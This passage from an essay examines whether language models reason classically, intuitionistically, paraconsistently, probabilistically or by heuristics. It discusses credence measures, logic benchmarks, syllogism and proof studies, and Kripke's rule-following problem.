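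Even if every pair were reliable, the method would not show that a model reasons with four values, because the logic comes from outside the model. A separate program queries the model only about simple statements and stores the answers so that they can't change. It then computes the values of compound statements using the rules of a paraconsistent logic, which treats the four values as Belnap–Dunn logic does. The program gets the value of not-A by swapping the two entries for A, without querying the model about not-A. Allen and colleagues prove that the system's proof rules match its definition of validity, but the proof would hold even if the model's answers were random.

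The extended version of the paper, *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026), states that its aim is to make a logic reason with a language model, not the reverse. It applies the system to 228 stated and 712 inferred claims about the safety of medicines. The program found 92 contradictions, including one involving the inference that opioids are not addictive. It did not go on to infer every other claim, because its rules block explosion, the principle that anything follows from a contradiction. The result therefore does not show what the language model itself would infer.

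Researchers could test the model itself by asking it to verify and refute not-A directly. If it handles negation as Belnap–Dunn logic does, it should verify not-A exactly when it refutes A, and refute not-A exactly when it verifies A.

### Whether separate answers fit together

Degrees of belief give a finer test than yes-or-no verdicts. In probability theory, the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1. To apply this to a language model, researchers need a number for how strongly it accepts a statement. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose asking "Is it the case that A?" and computing

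cr(A) = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Here P(assent) is the total probability of replies such as "yes" or "sure", and P(dissent) is the total probability of replies such as "no". The formula leaves out replies that avoid the question.

Suppose we ask a model whether a bridge is open, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2. Its credence, or degree of belief, that the bridge is open is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. When we ask separately whether the bridge is *not* open, it gives "yes" 0.3 and "no" 0.5, so its credence that the bridge is not open is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The two credences should add up to 1 but add up to 1.125, so the model is incoherent by 0.125. Testing this takes two questions because the shares of "yes" and "no" for a single question always add up to 1.

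Adding the probability that a model answers "yes" to a question to the probability that it answers "yes" to the negated question gives a sum near 1 if the model treats the statement as simply true or false. A sum well above 1 resembles "both", and a sum well below 1 resembles "neither". But a model that leans towards "yes" will have sums above 1 for every statement. "No" is also an ambiguous reply to a negative question such as "Is the bridge not open?", since people sometimes use it to agree that the bridge isn't open. Sums that stay high or low for particular statements under several wordings, while those for similar statements stay near 1, would be better evidence for a third value.

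Zheng and colleagues found another mismatch between separate answers. They had models choose what a speaker could say in a given situation. If her evidence showed that it was raining but she believed it was not, the models chose only the statement that it was not raining. But when they had to infer the speaker's situation from what she said, they accepted that this same speaker might have said "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Reasoning before answering made such mismatches more frequent. In that reasoning, the models often cited a known rule about Moore's paradox, so they may apply a remembered rule to one question without applying its consequences to the other.

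*LogiConBench* (2026) tests a related ability, but it puts all the statements in one prompt. In one task, the model has to list every consistent way to label the statements true or false. For the statements "A or B", "A" and "A and B", only four of the eight possible labelings are consistent: all true, all false, only the last one false, and only the first one true.

After seeing worked examples with reasoning, GPT-5, the best of the 14 models tested, listed exactly the expected labels for 41% of problems with two statements and 16% of those with five. It did much better at judging whether a given set of labels was consistent, with 93% correct for two statements and 90% for five. Listing every possibility requires a demanding search, and one omission makes the whole answer wrong, so the low scores aren't evidence that GPT-5 tolerates contradictions.

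The answer key may also contain errors. As the paper describes it, the program that builds the key follows a chain of relations between pairs of statements. For example, a chain can run from "A and B" to A, from A to its opposite not-A, and from not-A to "not-A or B". If "A and B" is true, then A is true and not-A is false, so the last link allows "not-A or B" to be false. But "A and B" also makes B true, so "not-A or B" must be true. Unless a later step catches such cases, the key accepts some contradictory labels. Even a perfect key would assume classical logic, because it allows only the labels true and false.

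### Whether models ought to be consistent

These tests treat incoherence as a fault. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether that is justified, and distinguish between irrational and arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fail to meet a standard that applies to them, while a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it.

They argue that a model trained only to predict text is closer to the toaster. Its task is to match its training data, which comes from many people who disagree. A model that does this well should reproduce their contradictions, so requiring it to be coherent would work against that task. Its internal states may represent the world, but they succeed when they help to predict text, whereas a belief succeeds only if it is true.

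Further training can change this. If people reward a model for truthful answers, truth becomes a standard for its internal states, which may then count as beliefs. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so contradictory beliefs fail that standard. On this view, the same contradiction could be a fault in a fine-tuned model but not in the base model it came from. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters reward answers they believe are true, which weakens the argument because those beliefs are sometimes wrong.

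*Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues that current models have no internal representation of propositions, the things that can be true or false, and that truth therefore can't constrain their output in the way factual discourse requires. If so, a model that gives conflicting answers doesn't have contradictory beliefs, because it has no beliefs. The interventions along truth directions count against the strongest form of this claim, since changing activations along those directions changes which statements a model labels as true. But they don't show that a model has a stable commitment to each statement across questions, which is what a norm of coherence would govern.

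In their argument for coherence, Hofweber and colleagues also hold that people should avoid contradictions because they learn from a world that contains none. Dialetheists would reject that premise because they think some contradictions are true. They could accept truth as the standard for belief and still think a model should sometimes accept both A and not-A, for instance when A is "This sentence is false".

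## How well each candidate logic fits the evidence

There are five main accounts of how models already reason: classical logic with performance errors, intuitionistic logic, paraconsistent logic, reasoning with probabilities, and a collection of learned heuristics that belongs to no single logic. Whether models ought to be consistent is a separate question. Defenders of each account can explain away findings that seem to conflict with it, so the most useful evidence comes from testing predictions that only one account makes.

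### Classical logic with performance errors

A model might reason classically but still make errors, because it has too few layers for a long argument or because the plausibility of a conclusion affects its answer. These errors don't necessarily show that it uses a different logic, just as people who know how to multiply don't use a different arithmetic when they get a long calculation wrong.

The best behavioural evidence for this account comes from testing models on syllogisms where Aristotle's logic and modern classical logic disagree. In Aristotle's logic, "all unicorns are hairy" implies that unicorns exist. In modern logic it doesn't, because the statement is true if there are no unicorns. Nine of the 24 traditionally valid forms of syllogism depend on this assumption and are invalid in modern logic. *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 9,600 syllogisms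 in these 24 forms, in English and Chinese. GPT-5 accepted every syllogism in the 15 forms valid in both logics and rejected every one in the other nine. Qwen3-8B agreed with modern logic on 65–70% of the English syllogisms when it answered directly and on 97–98% when it reasoned first.

Zang and colleagues conclude that models shift from traditional to modern logic as they get larger. The evidence that GPT-5 follows modern logic is convincing, but the evidence that small models follow traditional logic is weak, because every syllogism in the test is valid in traditional logic. A model that always answers "valid" would score 100% for traditional logic and 62.5% for modern logic, almost exactly the scores of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B. Even GPT-5's perfect score doesn't distinguish classical from intuitionistic logic, since the two agree on all 24 forms.

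The strongest evidence against the classical account is how models treat "if". They mostly rejected the inference about the soaked match, which is valid for the material conditional. This is hard to dismiss as a performance error, because people also reject the inference and seem right to do so. A defender can reply that "if" has some other meaning in English and that models are classical about "not", "and" and "or", which saves the account by limiting it to those three words.

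Researchers could distinguish classical reasoning with errors from heuristics by checking what the network has computed when it gives a wrong answer. Kean and Boix-Adsera found a direction in the middle layers that encodes judgments of validity. Suppose a model rejects a valid argument because its conclusion is implausible. If the model reasoned correctly and the error arose later, the activation along that direction should still indicate "valid". If it indicates "invalid", plausibility has affected the inference itself, and "performance error" no longer describes the mistake well.

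### Intuitionistic logic and the argument from assertion

The case for intuitionistic logic starts from inferentialism, the view that a sentence's meaning lies in its role in inference rather than in a relation between language and the world. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that this view, which the philosopher Robert Brandom developed, suits language models better than theories that define meaning by truth conditions. One reason they give is that what counts as true for a model is relative to its training data. They propose that truth for a model is a kind of consensus, which people help shape by rating its answers during training.

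The philosopher Michael Dummett argued from a related view of human language to intuitionistic logic. Applied to a model, the argument goes like this:

1. A model learns only how people use sentences, which includes when they assert them and what they infer from them.
2. So its grasp of a sentence consists in knowing when someone may assert it.
3. A valid inference must therefore preserve the right to assert, rather than truth.
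4. For many statements, nobody has the right to assert A or the right to assert not-A.
5. Asserting an "or" statement requires the right to assert one of its parts.
6. So "A or not-A" is not a general law.

The fifth step is the weakest. It holds for proofs as Brouwer understood them, but people also use "or" without knowing which option is true. Someone holding a wrapped parcel can say that it either contains a book or doesn't. Much of the text that models learn from uses "or" this way, and the text also includes many proofs by contradiction. A model that learned meaning entirely from use could therefore have learned classical inferences. Inferentialism is a theory of where meaning comes from, and it doesn't determine which inferences give "or" and "not" their meaning.

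Some evidence also suggests that models don't apply a strict standard of assertion. Zheng and colleagues found that models accept a speaker's assertion if she believes it, even when it goes against her evidence. This standard is looser than requiring good evidence, and much looser than requiring proof.

A defender might point to models that will assert neither A nor not-A. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) asked four small models whether some premises entailed a conclusion and, separately, its negation. Qwen2.5-3B almost never contradicted itself, but it committed to "true" or "false" in only 7.4% of 204 problems. TinyLlama-1.1B committed in 79.4%, but its probabilities for the two "yes" answers added up to more than 1 in every problem.

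Qwen may accept neither "A" nor "not-A" simply because it lacks information, and a classical reasoner in that position would still accept "A or not-A". In classical logic, the premise "today is Sunday" entails neither "the bridge is open" nor "the bridge is not open", but it entails "the bridge is open or the bridge is not open". Only a refusal to accept "A or not-A" would favour intuitionistic logic, and Mohammad and Hasan didn't ask Qwen about that statement.

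### Testing excluded middle and double negation elimination

No published study seems to have tested directly whether a language model accepts excluded middle or double negation elimination as a general law. The closest evidence comes from Wang and Shi's experiment with modus tollens, in which the stronger models usually accepted conclusions that depend on double negation elimination. This finding is the strongest evidence against the intuitionistic account, although the models may have treated "isn't" in everyday sentences as switching between two options.

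A direct test could compare the step from A to not-not-A, which both logics accept, with the step from not-not-A to A, which only classical logic accepts. The two steps use the same words, so any general difficulty with double negation should affect both.

Testing for excluded middle requires a more indirect question, because a model can recite the law from a textbook. Suppose a prompt contains the rules "if the dax is a wug, the gate is locked" and "if the dax is not a wug, the gate is locked". In classical logic, it follows that the gate is locked, but in intuitionistic logic, it follows only that the gate is not not locked. A model that concludes that the gate is locked has in effect used excluded middle, even though the law never appears in the prompt. The prompt would have to rule out the ordinary assumption that a gate is either locked or unlocked, for example by replacing "locked"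 with an invented property.

### Using a logic and running on one

A language model can write proofs in one logic even if a different logic, or none, describes how it gets from one internal state to the next. Similarly, a person who reasons classically can learn to write intuitionistic proofs, and a computer that works in binary can do decimal arithmetic.

An, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learn from Failure*, trained Llama-2-7B to prove theorems of intuitionistic propositional logic. The model proposed one step at a time, and the proof checker Lean computed what remained to prove. The training set covered 109,887 theorems and included failed attempts so that the model could learn to backtrack from dead ends. The model proved all 1,000 new theorems of the kind it had trained on and 88.7% of 1,000 others with longer proofs. A version trained only on successful steps proved 59.3% of the theorems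 with longer proofs.

This is impressive for an old and small model, but it doesn't show that the model would avoid inferences that are valid only in classical logic. Every theorem in the test had an intuitionistic proof. As *Internal and External Calculi* (2023) notes, intuitionistic logic is a proper part of classical logic, so all of these theorems are classically valid too. A better test would include formulas that only classical logic can prove, such as Peirce's law (if "if A then B" implies A, then A). A prover that has learned the limits of intuitionistic logic should exhaust its options on these formulas and stop without finding a proof.

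*Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?* (2025) reports that Llama models can also learn to reason well in Boolean logic, which is classical. If the same family of models can learn either logic, success with one is poor evidence about which logic the models implement internally.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that in Lean a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type, which a small trusted program checks. Lean's core is constructive and has no built-in rule of excluded middle. But Lean also supplies an axiom of choice, from which excluded middle follows, and mathematicians use it freely. Lean can list the axioms behind any proof, so researchers can find out whether a model's proof is classical, but the list gives them no information about the forward passes that produced the proof.

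Translations between the logics further weaken the inference from a network's proofs to its internal mechanism. In propositional logic, putting "not not" in front of any classical theorem turns it into an intuitionistic theorem. A system that ran on intuitionistic logic could therefore prove the doubly negated version of any such classical theorem, then write the theorem without the two negations.

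### Paraconsistent logic that keeps statements apart

In Jaśkowski's logic, a statement holds in a discussion if it is true according to at least one participant, and a conclusion follows if it holds in every discussion where all the premises hold. Unlike LP, this logic is non-adjunctive, which means that A and B can both hold without "A and B" holding.

Suppose Ana believes that the bridge is open and Ben believes that it isn't. Both statements hold in the discussion, but explosion fails because neither person's beliefs imply that Ana owns a bicycle. The logic also doesn't automatically combine compatible statements from different people. If Ana believes that the bridge is open and Ben believes that the toll is free, it doesn't follow that anyone believes both.

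Modus ponens fails for the same reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If Ana accepts A, and Ben accepts "if A then B" because he rejects A, neither has to accept B. Jaśkowski added a special conditional, roughly "if some participant asserts A, then B", for which modus ponens holds.

This logic may suit a model whose answers vary with the prompt, because the training text comes from people who disagree. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves a simple case. Two authors contribute equally to the training data, and one always asserts A while the other always asserts not-A. Their styles differ, so each style is evidence of who is writing. Let ρ measure how strongly style and author go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). A model that predicts this text perfectly gives A a probability of

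- (1 + ρ)/2 in the first author's style
- (1 − ρ)/2 in the second author's style

If ρ is 0.6, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Someone who could sell a bet on A at 0.8 and buy it back at 0.2 would gain 0.6 whether or not A is true. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the text perfectly. In experiments on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Dragonevskiy found that probabilities were close to coherent within one question format, but that changing the format or adding a negation allowed guaranteed gains of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

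Each author is consistent but the model as a whole is not, which is the situation Jaśkowski's logic describes. A simpler description assigns beliefs to instances of the model. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), instances share the same weights but can come to hold different beliefs in different contexts. On this description, two instances that give contradictory answers are like two people who disagree, and each may reason classically.

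A better test therefore puts the conflict into a single prompt. A pair of premises from *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (2024) can be adapted to the bridge example as two reports, "the bridge is open and the toll is free" and "the bridge is not open and the ferry runs".

| Approach | The toll is free | The ferry runs | The toll is free and the ferry runs | Anna owns a bicycle |
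|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LP | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Jaśkowski's logic | yes | yes | no | no |
| Some maximal consistent subset | yes | yes | no | no |
| Every maximal consistent subset | no | no | no | no |

The third column matters most for non-adjunctive logic. A model that accepts each conclusion but not their conjunction is keeping the two reports apart. Researchers could distinguish Jaśkowski's logic from reasoning with some consistent subset of the premises by using two reports that don't conflict. The subset method joins compatible premises, while Jaśkowski's logic does so only with a special "and".

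Models' ordinary success with rules is evidence against the strict form of Jaśkowski's logic within a prompt, which would treat each sentence as the view of a different person. The attention heads that Hong and colleagues traced instead combine a rule from one sentence with a fact from another. The tax cases are the hardest for paraconsistent accounts in general to explain, because the models seemed to ignore one side of the contradiction.

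### Degrees of belief

A language model outputs probabilities, so perhaps its reasoning is also a matter of degree. This account easily explains defaults, which are general rules that allow exceptions. Most dogs have tails, so a dog named David probably has one, but learning that he lost it in an accident makes that improbable.

The best evidence comes from the law of total probability. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a news source is careful. It gives a 90% probability that a report is true if the source is careful, and 50% if it is careless. The overall probability that the report is true should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%.

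*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) asked seven models for each of these numbers in separate prompts. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points from the figures its other answers implied, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. No prompt contained the answers to the others, so the models could not simply adjust one number to match the rest.

The same study contains the strongest evidence against a general probabilistic account. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions. All seven models were nearly coherent on artificial problems that stated every probability, which can be solved by calculation. The gaps were largest when claims had several linked parts and likelihoods were described only in words such as "usually". For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average gap on these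 claims was about as large as the difference between 50% and 69%. The models also reasoned in writing before answering, so even the coherent ones may have applied probability theory in that reasoning without implementing it internally.

A system's probabilities can also be perfectly coherent without carrying any information about the correct answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives the example of a system that must choose among three labels and always assigns a probability of 1/3 to each label and 2/3 to each label's negation.

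Models look much less coherent when measured with probes than when judged by their answers. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), the probabilities that probes assigned to "true", "false" and "neither" met all four coherence conditions in at most 0.206% of cases for any model and topic. But the study allowed for almost no rounding error, so this figure doesn't measure how large the violations were.

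Probability is only a partial alternative to classical logic, because standard probability theory still gives "A or not-A" a probability of 1 and "A and not-A" a probability of 0. But it makes a distinctive prediction about long arguments. The philosopher Ernest Adams showed that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can equal but not exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. Ten premises that are each 95% probable can therefore leave a conclusion only 50% probable. If a model reasons with probabilities, its confidence in a conclusion that needs all ten premises should depend on how their uncertainties combine, whatever the subject. If it relies on familiar patterns, its confidence may depend more on the wording.

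A probabilistic reasoner can look non-adjunctive because it may be confident of each of ten premises but doubt that all ten are true. The two accounts differ on contradictions. Within one context, coherent probabilities for A and not-A can't both exceed 50%, whereas Jaśkowski's logic allows a reasoner to accept both.

### A collection of heuristics

The remaining account is that models have learned many partial methods, each good enough for the texts it was learned from. This fits many failures, including shortcut heads that ignore "not", answers that change with the order of the premises, and facts that models can recall in only one direction. High scores don't rule it out, because *LogicSkills* (2026) finds that conventional language models can be accurate on logical tasks without the explicit procedures that standard logical methods rely on. However, it also finds that models trained to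 reason have a broader and more systematic set of skills.

Researchers can use "heuristics" to explain any result after the fact, so the account is most convincing when they identify a heuristic and use it to predict particular mistakes. Yoon and colleagues came close to doing this when they linked errors on negated questions to the answers each model tends to give.

The main evidence against the heuristics view is generalisation to new content. The validity direction that Kean and Boix-Adsera found also worked for invented words and unfamiliar phrasings, and the rule-finding heads worked with arbitrary letters. A method that applies modus ponens correctly to any content is hard to distinguish from a rule, even if someone calls it a heuristic.

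Researchers could test whether a model uses the same components for different inferences. Modus tollens and disjunctive syllogism, for example, both depend on "not". If the model handles negation with one general mechanism, disabling it should impair both inferences, and replacing its output should change both answers in line with the logical rules. If the model uses separate heuristics, researchers should be able to impair one inference without affecting the other. Models may well combine the two, with shared mechanisms for common steps and special methods for familiar kinds of question.

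### Why answers alone can't settle the matter

Even the results of a very long series of tests would fit more than one logic. The classic version of this problem comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Jackman's *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* describes the central example, in which a person has never added a number above 56. All of that person's past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The problem is to explain what makes 125, rather than 5, the right answer to 68 + 57.

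It's easy to invent a logical counterpart, such as a rule that follows classical logic for arguments of up to a thousand words and LP for longer ones. No set of tests limited to arguments of a thousand words or fewer could distinguish this rule from classical logic.

The problem also arises for well-motivated logics. *The Disjunction-Free Fragment of D2 is Three-Valued* (Omori, 2025) shows that Jaśkowski's logic, when limited to "not" and his special versions of "and" and "if", has exactly the same valid inferences as a three-valued logic whose "not" works as it does in LP. No experiment limited to these words could therefore show whether a reasoner is tracking people who disagree or giving some statements a third value.

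The two logics differ once they include an ordinary "or". Given A and not-A, the three-valued logic with LP's "or" allows the conclusion that "A or not-A" is false, because in that logic the statement is both true and false. Jaśkowski's logic does not allow this conclusion, because every participant accepts "A or not-A".

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models and concludes that a model based only on finitely many past uses can't capture what an expression means. But a trained network is more than a record of past uses, because its weights determine its output probabilities for any input it can accept, including sums and arguments that nobody has tried.

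Internal evidence can therefore narrow the choice. In Palumbo and colleagues' 2-SAT network, for example, it favoured classical over intuitionistic logic when the answers alone could not. A network that performed quaddition would need a component that responds to numbers of 57 or more, and a network that switched logics after a thousand words would need one that responds to length. Researchers could look for such a component and disable it.

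*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that studying a network's parameters can't reveal the rule for applying a word, because that rule "exists only through usage". This seems too strong if it means that we can't predict how a network will treat new cases, since interventions can show that. It is more plausible as a claim about which answers count as correct. If a network answers 5 to 68 + 57, a complete account of its circuits would explain why, but would not determine whether it had added wrongly or quadded correctly. The classical account has the same problem, because calling an answer a performance error already assumes which rule the model implements.
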